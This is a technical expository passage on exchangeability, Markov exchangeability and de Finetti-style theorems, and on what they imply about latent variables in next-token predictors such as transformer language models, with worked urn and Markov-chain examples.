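# Markov and partial exchangeability, and what they show about hidden variables in next-token predictors

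## Background: next-token prediction, hidden variables and de Finetti's theorem

A next-token predictor takes a sequence of symbols and returns a probability for every symbol that could come next. In a language model the symbols, or tokens, are words and pieces of words, but they can also be coin tosses or the colours of balls. People who study these predictors often want to say that one has inferred something not stated in its input, such as the topic of a document or the bias of a coin. Exchangeability, Markov exchangeability and partial exchangeability are relevant to such claims. Each is a symmetry of a probability distribution over sequences, meaning that certain rearrangements of a sequence leave its probability unchanged. A family of theorems that began with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti around 1930 connects these symmetries to hidden variables. The theorems show that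 a sequence with one of these symmetries behaves exactly as if someone had first picked a value for a hidden variable and then generated the symbols accordingly.

### From next-token probabilities to a law

A predictor supplies one probability at a time. The chain rule multiplies these into a probability for a whole sequence:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = T(y₁) · T(y₂ | y₁) · T(y₃ | y₁, y₂) ⋯ T(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

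Here T(y | past) is the probability that the predictor assigns to y after that past. If it gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "cat" 0.01 after "the", and "sat" 0.1 after "the cat", then it gives the opening "the cat sat" a probability of 0.00005. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, any choice of next-token probabilities determines exactly one distribution over infinite sequences, called the predictor's law. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) applies this theorem to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. Two predictors that agree on every next-token probability have the same law, even if they work differently inside. So asking whether a predictor has latent structure means first asking whether its law can be written as a distribution generated using a hidden variable, and if so, what kind.

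Training gives a reason to expect that a next-token predictor can capture the effects of a hidden variable. The standard training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it. Aswadi and colleagues explain that minimising the average loss amounts to minimising the divergence between the distribution of the training data and that of the predictor. If the data come from a process with a hidden variable, an ideal predictor reproduces the distribution of that process, including every pattern the hidden variable produces, although the variable never appears in the input. Real networks do this only approximately.

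Language models also have a special symbol that ends the text. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give an example of a tiny model over two letters in which the finite strings have a total probability of only one third, and the other two thirds goes to strings that never end. They proved that this cannot happen with transformer language models, whose texts end with probability one.

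### What stays and what moves

A story begins, "Marta carried the lamp from the kitchen down to the cellar. She set it on the floor and looked around the". A good guess at the next word depends on the author and genre, which are static latents, hidden variables that the process generating the text draws once per sequence and then keeps fixed. It also depends on where Marta is, which is an evolving state, a hidden variable that can change from token to token, as it does here when she goes from the kitchen to the cellar.

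A law is a mixture if one can produce it by drawing a static latent θ from some distribution Π and then generating the whole sequence from the component law P_θ that θ selects:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ P_θ(y₁, …, yₙ) dΠ(θ)

Π is the mixing measure and acts as a Bayesian prior over θ. As tokens arrive, Bayes' rule updates it to a posterior that favours the values of θ under which those tokens were likely. The mixture's next-token distribution, called the posterior predictive distribution, is the average of the components' next-token distributions under this posterior. Topic models, which draw each document's words from that document's own blend of topics, are mixtures in this sense.

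The statistician Cosma Shalizi works through a small example in his notebook page *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012). One coin lands heads 75% of the time and another 25%. Someone picks one of the two at random, keeps the choice secret, and tosses it repeatedly. The first toss comes up heads with probability one half. After h heads in n tosses, the odds in favour of the head-biased coin are 3^(2h−n) to 1. Three heads in a row therefore make the odds 27 to 1, and the probability of a fourth head rises to about 0.73. Although the tosses would be independent if the coin were known, here they are dependent, because each one gives information about which coin was picked and therefore about the other tosses. The odds depend only on h and n, so a predictor could return the right probabilities without any component that one would naturally label "which coin".

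A mixture can also combine processes whose draws are dependent, such as Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the distribution of the next symbol depends only on the current symbol. A transition matrix specifies these distributions, with one row of probabilities for each current symbol. A mixture of Markov chains has a static latent variable, the matrix, even though the visible symbols keep changing.

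In a hidden Markov model (HMM), an unseen Markov chain moves from state to state, and each state emits a visible symbol with its own probabilities. An observer who knows the model but has seen only the symbols so far can at best hold a probability distribution over the current hidden state, called the belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for updating it. Let the row vector η list the observer's current probabilities for the states, and let the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ hold the joint probabilities of emitting symbol x and moving from each state to each possible next state. After x appears, the new belief state is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries, so that the probabilities add up to one.

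Their introductory example has three states, which emit a 0, a 1 and a random bit in a repeating cycle. An observer who arrives at an unknown moment assigns each state a probability of one third. If the first two symbols are 01, the 0 must have been the fixed one, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. The random bit therefore comes next, and then a 0. If the first two symbols are 10, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is one half at the start, after 01 and after 10. But the probability of a 1 two steps ahead is one half at the start, zero after 01 and three quarters after 10. Different beliefs about the hidden state can therefore give the same next-token distribution but different distributions over longer continuations.

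The two descriptions overlap, because an HMM whose hidden chain never leaves its starting state is a mixture. Modelling text may well require both at once. For example, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues modelled documents as a mixture of HMMs in an influential account of how language models learn from examples in a prompt.

### De Finetti's theorem

So far we have derived the law of a sequence from a hidden variable. De Finetti worked in the other direction, in a paper he presented at the 1928 International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna. *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"* (Alvarez-Melis and Broderick, 2015) gives the paper in English. He proposed calling a repeatable phenomenon "random" when all sequences of n trials with the same number of successes have the same probability. This property is now called exchangeability. A finite sequence is exchangeable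 if it has the same probability under every reordering, and an infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first n terms are exchangeable for every n. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are the tosses of the secretly chosen coin, because their joint probability depends only on the number of heads.

De Finetti showed that the secret coin is essentially the only way to get an infinite exchangeable sequence. Fortini and Petrone (2024) state the theorem in two parts in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*.

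1. With probability one, the empirical frequencies converge: the share of each symbol among the first n draws settles down as n grows. The limit is random, in that it can differ from one run of the process to another.
2. Given that limit, the draws are independent, and each of them follows the limiting distribution.

For sequences of zeros and ones this means that any particular sequence of n draws with h ones has probability

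P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p^h (1 − p)^(n−h) dμ(p)

where μ is the distribution of the limiting frequency p. Only one μ fits a given law. The hidden variable is therefore nothing mysterious. It is the long-run frequency, which anyone could read off the complete infinite sequence, and it is hidden only in the sense that nobody has seen the rest of the sequence yet. Fortini and Petrone add that the next-symbol probabilities converge to the same limit as the frequencies, so a predictor with an exchangeable law ends up forecasting the frequencies it has observed.

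We can see why the theorem holds by comparing the sequence to draws from an urn. Suppose an exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones has length N, and we know how many ones it contains but not where they are. By exchangeability, every arrangement is equally likely, so reading the first k symbols is the same as drawing k balls without replacement from an urn of N balls in those proportions. If N is much larger than k, putting each ball back after drawing it barely changes the probabilities, and it makes the draws independent with a constant probability. The difference disappears as N grows to infinity with k fixed. Since we don't generally know the proportion of ones, the distribution of the sequence is an average, over the possible proportions, of the distributions for independent draws.

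The theorem describes the law of the data, not the mechanism that generated them. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with an urn that holds balls of two colours in unknown proportion. Someone who judges the order of the draws to be uninformative will assign them the same law as if the urn's composition had been chosen at random from a prior, even though the composition is actually fixed but unknown. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) likewise concludes that, in Bayesian modelling generally, the judgement of exchangeability supports the use of a latent parameter without requiring belief in a "true" model.

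### An urn with a uniform prior

After seeing r ones and s zeros, a simple predictor gives probability (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) that the next symbol is a one. This rule is stated without an urn or a prior. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the predictions for its symbols, which is 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4 = 1/12 for 1, 0, 0. The sequences 0, 1, 0 (1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4) and 0, 0, 1 (1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4) also have probability 1/12. In general, any sequence with r ones and s zeros has probability r! s!/(r + s + 1)!, whatever their order. The distribution is therefore exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem applies.

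The mixing measure in this case is the uniform distribution, so before any draw, every proportion of ones between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In his 1928 paper, de Finetti showed that under this distribution every number of ones in n draws, from 0 to n, has the same probability, 1/(n + 1), and he derived the prediction rule from it.

Suppose that 32 draws have produced 5 ones and 27 zeros. Bayes' rule multiplies the flat prior by p⁵(1 − p)²⁷ and normalises the result, which gives a Beta(6, 28) posterior. Its mean, 6/34 or about 0.176, is also the probability of a one on the next draw. This is slightly higher than the raw frequency, 5/32 or about 0.156, because the flat prior pulls the estimate towards one half. The posterior still has a standard deviation of about 0.064, and this uncertainty affects the joint probability of two or more future draws. The probability that the next two draws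 are both ones is 6/34 · 7/35, about 0.035, whereas two independent draws with a known probability of 6/34 would give about 0.031. Aswadi and colleagues use this prompt, 5 ones and 27 zeros, as their first test of what a trained transformer has learned.

Exchangeability guarantees that a mixing measure exists but does not determine which one. After the same 32 draws, someone who knows that the source is one of Shalizi's two coins would put the odds for the tail-biased coin at 3²² to 1, more than thirty billion to one, and the probability that the next draw is a head at almost exactly 0.25. De Finetti complained that people "frequently used (and even abused)" the formula (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which is exact only when the mixing measure is uniform.

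### Finite sequences

The urn argument works only because N grows without limit. Suppose an urn holds one black and one white ball, and both are drawn without replacement. The orders black-white and white-black each have probability one half, so the pair is exchangeable, but it is not a mixture of independent draws with probability p of black. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) explain why in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*. Two blacks never occur, so the average of p² under the mixing measure would have to be zero, which means p would be 0 with certainty. Two whites never occur either, so p would also have to be 1 with certainty, which is a contradiction.

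In a mixture of independent draws, the covariance between two draws equals the variance of the hidden long-run average, so it cannot be negative. Drawing balls from an urn without replacement until it is empty gives negative covariance, because a black ball on the first draw leaves fewer black balls for the second. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár observes in his note *Characterising Infinite Exchangeability by Positive Correlation* that one cannot extend such a sequence by even one draw and keep it exchangeable. With the two-ball urn, a third draw that preserved the symmetry would require every pair among the three to differ in colour, which is impossible with two colours.

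A short stretch of a long exchangeable sequence is close to a mixture of independent draws. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the distance between the law of the first k terms of an exchangeable sequence of length n and the nearest such mixture. The distance is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two laws give to any one event. If there are c possible symbols, it is at most 2ck/n. A second bound, k(k − 1)/n, does not depend on the number of symbols and follows from the urn argument. Draws with and without replacement can differ only if the draws with replacement pick the same ball twice. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair coincides with probability 1/n, so the chance of a repeat is at most k(k − 1)/(2n). Doubling this gives the bound. Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples showing that neither rate can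 be improved.

For ten binary draws out of 10,000, the bound 2ck/n is 0.004, so no event's probability is off by more than 0.002. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same bound is 100, which is useless because the distance can never exceed 2. The other bound is still 0.009, but it grows quickly with the length of the stretch and reaches 0.99 for a hundred tokens out of 10,000.

This matters for language models because their texts end. Suppose each finished text continues with end symbols forever. The long-run frequency of the end symbol is then one, and by de Finetti's theorem an exchangeable law with that property would produce only end symbols. To apply the theorem to a language model, one must either leave out the end symbol and consider how the text would continue, or accept an approximation that is good only for short stretches.

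### Word order

A more serious obstacle is that the order of words matters. De Finetti noted in 1928 that many repeated events are not exchangeable. A marksman improves with practice and then tires, so his hits bunch together. Rainy days come in spells. A neighbour shaves at fairly regular intervals, so a record with all his shaving days in one week would be far less likely than one that spread them out.

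Text also departs from exchangeability, by an amount that can be measured. In *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families*, Montemurro and Zanette (2011) analysed 7,077 texts in eight languages, including Finnish, Chinese and Sumerian. They used a method based on data compression to estimate the entropy of each text, its average unpredictability per word, and compared it with the entropy of the same words in random order. If texts were exchangeable, shuffling would not change their entropy. In English, it raised the entropy from 5.7 to 9.1 bits per word. The uncertainty at each word was therefore about the same as in a choice among 52 equally likely words in the original order, and among about 550 after shuffling. The increase was between 3.0 and 3.6 bits per word in all eight languages, although the entropies themselves varied considerably more.

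Some languages have freer word order than English. In Czech, case endings mark who does what, so all six orders of the three words in "Robot maluje kočku" (the robot paints the cat) are grammatical and keep the same core meaning. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) tested whether such freedom makes a language easier to learn in scrambled form (*Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*). They trained small transformers from scratch on parliamentary speeches in ten European languages, after rearranging the words of every sentence by a permutation that depended only on the sentence's length. A fixed permutation destroys almost no information, so any worsening in the predictions reflects the predictor's difficulty with the new order. Across the languages, predictions got worse as the order became more irregular, but reversing each sentence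 did little harm. Czech and the other languages with free word order were, as a group, no more robust than the rest. A predictor with an exchangeable law would have done equally well under every permutation, because it assigns a sentence the same probability whatever the order of its words.

Full exchangeability is therefore far too strong for text. It is also cruder than it needs to be, because it allows the probability of a sequence to depend only on how often each word occurs, so "the robot paints the cat" and "the cat paints the robot" must have the same probability. Counting pairs of neighbouring words distinguishes the two sentences, since "robot paints" occurs only in the first and "cat paints" only in the second. A law whose probabilities may depend on these pair counts can respect much of word order, and under one further condition it still yields a static latent.

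## Markov exchangeability and mixtures of Markov chains

A law is Markov exchangeable if the probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and its transition counts, which are the number of times each symbol directly follows each symbol, itself included. The strings 001010, 010010 and 010100 all begin with 0, and in each of them 0 follows 0 once, 1 follows 0 twice and 0 follows 1 twice. No other string has this first symbol and these counts. A Markov exchangeable law therefore gives these three strings the same probability. Full exchangeability is a much stronger condition, since it requires all fifteen strings with four zeros and two ones to have the same probability.

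The definition does not need to mention the last symbol, because the first symbol and the transition counts determine it. A path enters and leaves every symbol equally often, except that it leaves its first symbol once without having entered it and enters its last symbol once without leaving it. The first symbol and the counts also determine how often each symbol occurs, so every exchangeable law is Markov exchangeable.

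Markov exchangeability is weaker than exchangeability, but it still severely restricts the distribution of long sequences, because strings with the same first symbol and the same table of transition counts must have the same probability. Di Cecco (2009), in *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences*, showed that the binary strings of length n that begin with 0 have 1 + n(n − 1)/2 different tables. There are 16 tables for 32 strings when n = 6, and 4,951 tables for about 6 × 10²⁹ strings when n = 100.

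Diaconis and Freedman called Markov exchangeability "partial exchangeability", a name that de Finetti had already used for a symmetry of observations that fall into groups. Later authors mostly write "Markov exchangeability", which avoids the ambiguity.

### The theorem of Diaconis and Freedman

Every Markov chain has a Markov exchangeable law. If p(x, y) is the probability of moving from x to y, a chain that starts at 0 produces each of our three strings with probability p(0, 0) · p(0, 1)² · p(1, 0)², because the strings contain the same transitions in different orders. Averaging over transition matrices preserves this equality, so a mixture of Markov chains is also Markov exchangeable.

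The harder direction is the converse, which Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved for recurrent processes. A process is recurrent if, with probability one, it returns to its starting symbol infinitely often. Their theorem is that a recurrent process is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is Markov exchangeable. For a process that starts at x₀, this means that

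P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₀, x₁) p(x₁, x₂) ⋯ p(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) dμ(p)

where p is a transition matrix and μ is the mixing measure. As in de Finetti's theorem, the latent is a quantity that one could compute from the complete infinite sequence. Divide the number of moves from x to y by the number of moves out of x. With probability one these ratios converge as the sequence grows, and their limits are the entries of the matrix. After only six symbols, 001010 gives the crude estimates 1/3 for 0 to 0, 2/3 for 0 to 1, and 1 for 1 to 0.

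The law determines the mixing measure, except for the matrix rows of symbols that the sequence never reaches. In *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002) describe a process on two symbols that, with some positive probability, stays at its first symbol forever. When that happens, the other symbol's row has no effect on the sequence, so it can be filled in arbitrarily. They restored uniqueness by adding an artificial symbol to which every unreachable symbol leads. Similarly, if a document would never use the word "zygote" however long it went on, there is no fact about what follows "zygote" in that document.

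### Cutting the sequence into blocks

*Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (Fortini and Petrone, 2014) outlines the proof, which reduces the problem to de Finetti's original theorem. The proof cuts the sequence just before each return to the starting symbol. This splits the string 001010 into the blocks 0, 01 and 01, plus a final 0 that opens the next block. It splits 010010 into 01, 0 and 01, plus the same final 0. The two strings contain the same blocks in different orders, and 010100 has them in the third possible order.

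Reordering the completed blocks doesn't change the transition counts, because every block begins with 0 and is followed by another 0. A Markov exchangeable law therefore gives every ordering of these blocks the same probability, so the sequence of blocks is exchangeable. Recurrence ensures that this sequence is infinite, so de Finetti's theorem applies to the blocks. The static latent is the long-run frequency of each kind of block, and given this latent, the blocks are independent draws from one distribution.

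We can do the same with words. The text "the dog chased the cat near the house" starts with "the" and contains the completed blocks "the dog chased" and "the cat near". Switching them gives "the cat near the dog chased the house". A Markov exchangeable law must give both texts the same probability, even though the dog chases the cat in the first and the cat chases the house in the second.

A sequence can have independent blocks without being a Markov chain. In the endless repetition 011011011…, every block is 011, so the blocks are trivially independent. But no Markov chain produces this sequence with certainty, because what follows a 1 depends on whether it is the first or second 1 in its pair. Markov exchangeability rules out such cases. It would require the strings 0110110 and 0111010 to have equal probability, because they have the same first symbol and transition counts, but the second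 never occurs.

With two symbols, the last step of the proof takes only a few lines. Each block is a 0 followed by some number m of ones. Let f(m) be the probability of such a block given the latent. Fixing the latent does not disturb the symmetry, because rearranging a finite stretch of the sequence leaves all long-run frequencies as they were. Now move a single 1 from a block with m′ ones to a block with m ones, where m is at least 1 and m′ at least 2. The transition counts stay the same, so

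f(m) f(m′) = f(m + 1) f(m′ − 1)

This holds for all such m and m′ only if the ratio f(m + 1)/f(m) is the same for every m ≥ 1. The chance that a run of ones ends at the next step then doesn't depend on how long the run has lasted. The process is therefore a Markov chain, and averaging over the latent gives a mixture of Markov chains. Diaconis and Freedman's proof covers any finite or countable set of symbols.

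### An urn for each symbol

The rule (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) kept one pair of counts for the whole sequence. A natural extension keeps separate counts for each current symbol. If the current symbol is x, the next symbol is y with probability

(α q(y) + number of earlier moves from x to y) / (α + number of earlier moves out of x)

Here q is an initial guess at the distribution of the next symbol, and α is the number of observations the guess counts for. Both may depend on x. An urn scheme gives the same rule. Each symbol has its own urn, which starts with α black balls and no others. At each step, we draw a ball from the current symbol's urn and return it with a new ball. If the drawn ball is coloured, the new one has the same colour. If it is black, the new one's colour is sampled from q. The new ball's colour is the next symbol, and we draw next from that symbol's urn.

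With two symbols, α = 2 and q(0) = q(1) = 1/2, this becomes add-one smoothing, in which one adds 1 to each count before computing the proportions. Given that the first symbol is 0, the probabilities of our two strings are

001010: 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/2 · 2/4 · 2/3 = 1/36

010010: 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4 · 2/3 = 1/36

In the first string, for example, the second factor is 1/3 because the path has left 0 once before and did not go to 1 that time. The third string, 010100, also has probability 1/36. The string 011000 has four zeros and two ones too, but its transition counts are different, and the rule gives it probability 1/72.

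The smoothed rule's predictions also differ from those of an exchangeable rule. In 001010, three transitions start from 0, and two of them go to 1, so the smoothed rule gives a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 3/5 that the next symbol is 1. The exchangeable rule, which pools all six symbols, gives (2 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 3/8. For the smoothed rule, the static latent is a transition matrix whose two rows are independent, each with a uniform prior. After 001010, the posterior for the probability of moving from 0 to 1 is Beta(3, 2), with mean 3/5, and the posterior for the probability of moving from 1 to 0 is Beta(3, 1), with mean 3/4.

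With more symbols, each row has a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to several probabilities that add up to one. Sandy Zabell's *Characterizing Markov exchangeable sequences* (1995) derives the urn rule from an assumption about the predictions instead of from a prior. As Fortini and Petrone report, Zabell considered recurrent, Markov exchangeable processes on finitely many symbols, and assumed that the probability of moving from x to y depends only on x, y, the number of earlier moves from x to y and the number of earlier moves out of x. If there are at least three symbols, the predictions must then have exactly the form of the urn rule, and the rows of the matrix must have independent Dirichlet priors. With only two symbols, those two counts already determine the whole row of counts, so the assumption is too weak to imply this result.

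Markov exchangeability and recurrence guarantee only that there is some distribution over transition matrices. Zabell's result shows that a predictor's rule can reveal more about this latent matrix: one further condition, on which counts the predictions depend on, determines the family of the distribution. This result is also why researchers use the urn rule as a standard of comparison for transformers trained on randomly drawn Markov chains.

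Other rules use counts from several rows. In an edge-reinforced random walk, a walker moves between the points of a network, choosing each connection with probability proportional to its weight. Each crossing adds 1 to the connection's weight in both directions, so a move from x to y also makes later moves from y to x more likely. The walk is Markov exchangeable, and on a finite network it is recurrent, so it is a mixture of Markov chains. All the chains in the mixture are reversible, so in the long run they move from x to y as often as from y to x. Fortini and Petrone prove that, for mixtures of recurrent Markov chains, the rows of the latent matrix are independent exactly when the predictions at x depend on no moves except those out of x, so a predictor that uses moves out of other symbols has a prior under which the rows are dependent.

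### Conditions on the predictions

Checking Markov exchangeability from the definition requires comparing the probabilities of whole strings. It would be easier to check the next-symbol predictions. Markov exchangeability requires these predictions to depend on the past only through the first symbol and the transition counts, which together also determine the current symbol. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Fortini and Petrone give a counterexample in which the symbols are whole numbers and the process starts at 0. At step n, it picks a number from 1 to n with equal probability. Its predictions depend only on the number of steps so far, which is the sum of the transition counts, so it meets this condition. Yet 0, 1, 2, 3, 1, 3 has probability 1/120, while 0, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3, which has the same transition counts, is impossible because 3 is not available at the second step.

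They proved that a predictor has a Markov exchangeable law if and only if it satisfies both the earlier condition and a second one. For the second condition, suppose that the current symbol is x and that the continuation leaves and returns to x twice, first through a string u followed by a string w, then through a string v followed by w. Swapping u and v must not change the continuation's probability. It is enough to check this for strings u, v and w that do not contain x and have no symbols in common.

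The test is much simpler for a predictor that uses only the current symbol x and the counts t of earlier moves out of x. Write p(y | x, t) for its predictions, and t + e_y for the counts after one more move from x to y. The law is Markov exchangeable if and only if

p(y | x, t) · p(z | x, t + e_y) = p(z | x, t) · p(y | x, t + e_z)

for all symbols x, y and z and all counts t. In words, going to y on this visit to x and to z on the next visit must be as likely as going to z first and then to y. The urn rule passes, because for different y and z each side is a product of the same two numerators divided by the same two denominators.

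Small changes to a prediction rule can break Markov exchangeability. Suppose we square the probabilities from add-one smoothing and rescale them to sum to one, as halving the sampling temperature does to a language model's next-token probabilities. The predictions still depend only on the counts. But after a single move from 0 to 0, the probability of going to 0 on this visit and to 1 on the next is 4/5 · 1/10 = 0.08, while the probability of the reverse order is 1/5 · 1/2 = 0.10. The new law is therefore not Markov exchangeable, so it is not a mixture of Markov chains, although the law given by add-one smoothing is.

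Fortini and Petrone show that when a predictor's law is recurrent and Markov exchangeable, its next-symbol distribution after the nth visit to x converges to row x of the latent transition matrix as n grows. The predictions made after many visits to x therefore approximate that row.

### Openings and endings

The process that produces 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … with certainty, staying at 1 forever, is Markov exchangeable but is not a mixture of Markov chains. Markov exchangeability requires strings with the same first symbol and transition counts to have equal probability. This holds trivially here, because each initial stretch of the sequence is the only string with its first symbol and transition counts. A Markov chain that starts at 0 and stays there with probability p begins 001 with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. A mixture of Markov chains therefore also begins 001 with probability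 at most 1/4, whereas this process does so with probability 1.

The process is not recurrent, because it leaves 0 for good. When a path leaves its starting symbol only once, Markov exchangeability allows any distribution for the length of the opening run, including one in which the length is always two. A Markov chain with a fixed transition matrix has the same chance of leaving at each step, so the length of its opening run follows a geometric distribution, and a mixture of chains gives a mixture of geometric distributions. A mixture of Markov chains does not have to be recurrent, though. For example, a chain that moves from 0 to 1 with probability one half at each step and then stays at 1 is not recurrent.

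Diaconis and Freedman also described what Markov exchangeability implies without recurrence. As Fortini and Petrone summarise their result, the process is a mixture of three kinds of component:

- recurrent Markov chains;
- processes that begin with a string of symbols to which they never return and then continue as a recurrent Markov chain;
- processes that never return infinitely often to any symbol, which requires an infinite supply of symbols.

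A language model has a finite vocabulary, so only the first two kinds matter here. A sequence of the second kind resembles a document with a formulaic opening, such as "Dear Sir" or a title and a date. Its static latent has two parts, one for the opening and one for the transition matrix of the rest.

Endings are a bigger problem. If a finished text continues with end symbols forever, no word returns after the end, so the whole text counts as the opening. Every Markov exchangeable law over finished texts can still be written as a mixture, by drawing a first symbol and a table of transition counts and then picking uniformly at random one of the texts that fit them. Because this works for every such law, it explains nothing. The latent variable only summarizes the finished text and isn't something behind it that could have produced other texts.

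Joining documents end to end, each beginning with the same start symbol, restores recurrence and makes each block a whole document. If the documents are independent of one another, the distribution of the blocks is fixed in advance, so by the argument above a Markov exchangeable stream must come from a single Markov chain. The stream then cannot have the latent we were looking for, one that differs from one document to the next.

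It is better to leave out the end symbol, as with exchangeable laws. Fortini and Petrone give a test of recurrence based on the probabilities that the predictor assigns, step by step, to the starting symbol. If their sum is infinite with probability one, the process is recurrent, and for Markov exchangeable laws the converse also holds. When all the urns have the same α and q, the urn rule gives the starting symbol x₀ a probability of at least α q(x₀)/(α + n) after n moves. If q(x₀) is positive, the sum of these terms is infinite, like that of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯. A language model also passes the test if its probability for the starting symbol never falls below some fixed positive level. One can also start the sequence after the opening, at a common word that is sure to come back. Recurrence is then a modest assumption about the continuation compared with Markov exchangeability.

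### Longer contexts

Markov exchangeability is demanding because it requires "the dog chased the cat near the house" and "the cat near the dog chased the house" to have the same probability. Both start with the same word and contain the same two-word sequences equally often. A law can distinguish them if its probabilities may also depend on counts of three-word sequences. More generally, partial exchangeability of order k requires the probability of a sequence to depend only on its first k symbols and on how often each symbol follows each run of k symbols. *Nonparametric Bayesian assessment of the order of dependence for binary sequences* (2004) uses this property to represent binary sequences as mixtures of chains of order k, in which the next symbol depends on the previous k. The theory carries over because a chain of order k becomes an ordinary Markov chain if one treats each run of k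 symbols as a single symbol. The recurrence condition then applies to the first run of k symbols.

With k = 2, our three strings no longer need to have equal probabilities, because their counts of three-symbol blocks differ. The string 001010 contains 101 but not 100, 010010 contains 100 but not 101, and 010100 contains both. Longer contexts let the law depend on more of the word order, but they also weaken the symmetry. Once k is almost as long as the text, every text has its own table of counts, so the symmetry no longer constrains the probabilities.

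The latent variable also grows with the chain's order k and the number of symbols m, since there are mᵏ contexts, each with m − 1 free probabilities. A binary chain has 2 parameters at k = 1 and 1,024 at k = 10. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion at k = 1 and 125 trillion at k = 2. A text of 1,000 tokens contains only 999 transitions, so even at k = 1 it provides evidence about a tiny part of the transition matrix. If the rows have independent priors, then the first time a token appears, the predictor can use only its prior to predict what follows.

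Statisticians have several ways to reduce this problem. The 2004 work on binary sequences infers k from the data, which complicates the computation because the number of parameters changes with k. *Bayesian analysis of variable-order, reversible Markov chains* constructs a prior from a reinforced random walk and extends it to chains whose contexts vary in length, so a model can include one long context without including every other context of that length. A third approach links the rows. Fortini and Petrone's review describes a scheme by Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen in which all the urns get their new colours from one shared urn, so a symbol that has become common after some contexts is a better guess after others. The result is still a mixture of Markov chains, but a few observations can inform many rows.

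### Finite stretches

Real texts are finite, and finite Markov exchangeability is weaker than the infinite kind. For example, the law that gives probability 1/3 to each of our three strings, and none to any other string of length six, is Markov exchangeable. We can extend it by one symbol and keep the symmetry, but only if that symbol is always a 1. If a 0 could follow 001010, the string 0010100 would have positive probability, and so would 0001010, which has the same transition counts. But 0001010 begins with 000101, which has probability zero. A similar check rules out both symbols at the next step, so the law has no Markov exchangeable extension to length eight. It therefore cannot be a mixture of Markov chains, because any such mixture extends to an infinite Markov exchangeable sequence.

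Zaman (1984), in *Urn Models for Markov Exchangeability*, described the basic components of the finite case as urns, and Di Cecco explains how they work. For our strings, the urn for 0 contains one ball marked 0 and two marked 1, and the urn for 1 contains two balls marked 0. One draws a ball without replacement, moves to the urn for the symbol marked on it, and repeats. The three possible orders of draws from the urn for 0 give the three strings. In general, some balls must be the last drawn from their urns. For the string 0110, the urn for 1 contains one ball marked 1 and one marked 0. If the 0 were drawn first, the path would return to the urn for 0, which is already empty, and the other ball would never be drawn. Because of these forced last moves, one cannot obtain the infinite theorem simply by making the urns larger, as one can with de Finetti's theorem. A further condition, such as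 recurrence, is needed.

Di Cecco also computed how rare extendible laws are among binary sequences that start with 0, by representing each law as a point in a geometric space and comparing volumes. Of the Markov exchangeable laws on four symbols, 75% extend to five symbols and 48% to ten. Of those on nine symbols, only 0.25% extend to ten. The figures show that a predictor could give equal probability to all short strings with the same counts and still be far from any mixture of Markov chains. However, volume is only one way to measure how common these laws are, and a trained predictor is not a random point in that space.

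The evidence is better when the short stretch belongs to a much longer sequence with the same symmetry. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, proved a counterpart to Diaconis and Freedman's result on finite exchangeable sequences. The theorem assumes that a sequence of length n is Markov exchangeable and also stationary, meaning that a stretch of a given length has the same distribution wherever it begins. Any k consecutive symbols, with k less than n, then have a distribution close to that of a mixture of Markov chains. Stationarity replaces recurrence, which has no meaning in a finite sequence. It excludes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, where the first two symbols are always 00 and the last two always 11. It also excludes most complete documents, because their first words are unlike the rest, so the theorem is better suited to a passage from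 the middle of a long text.

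## Partial exchangeability: treating each context as its own group

In 1938 de Finetti described a weaker symmetry than exchangeability for grouped observations. A distribution is partially exchangeable in his sense if reordering the observations within each group leaves their probability unchanged, though swapping observations between groups may change it. Markov chains fit this scheme if we treat each symbol as a context and group together the symbols that follow it. In a text, for example, one group holds the words that followed "the" and another holds those that followed "dog". This grouping leads to a second characterisation of mixtures of Markov chains, which also shows how the words after one context can give information about the words after another.

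### Two coins that are almost alike

Fortini and Petrone recount de Finetti's example of tossing two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, we may treat all the tosses as one exchangeable sequence. If the coins have nothing in common, their tosses form two separate exchangeable sequences, and the results of one coin don't affect our predictions for the other. If the coins are almost alike, the order of each coin's tosses is still irrelevant, but it matters which coin produced which result. The results of one coin still influence our predictions for the other, but in what de Finetti called a "less direct manner". He noted that the same situation arises when two people toss one coin, or when one person tosses it at different temperatures.

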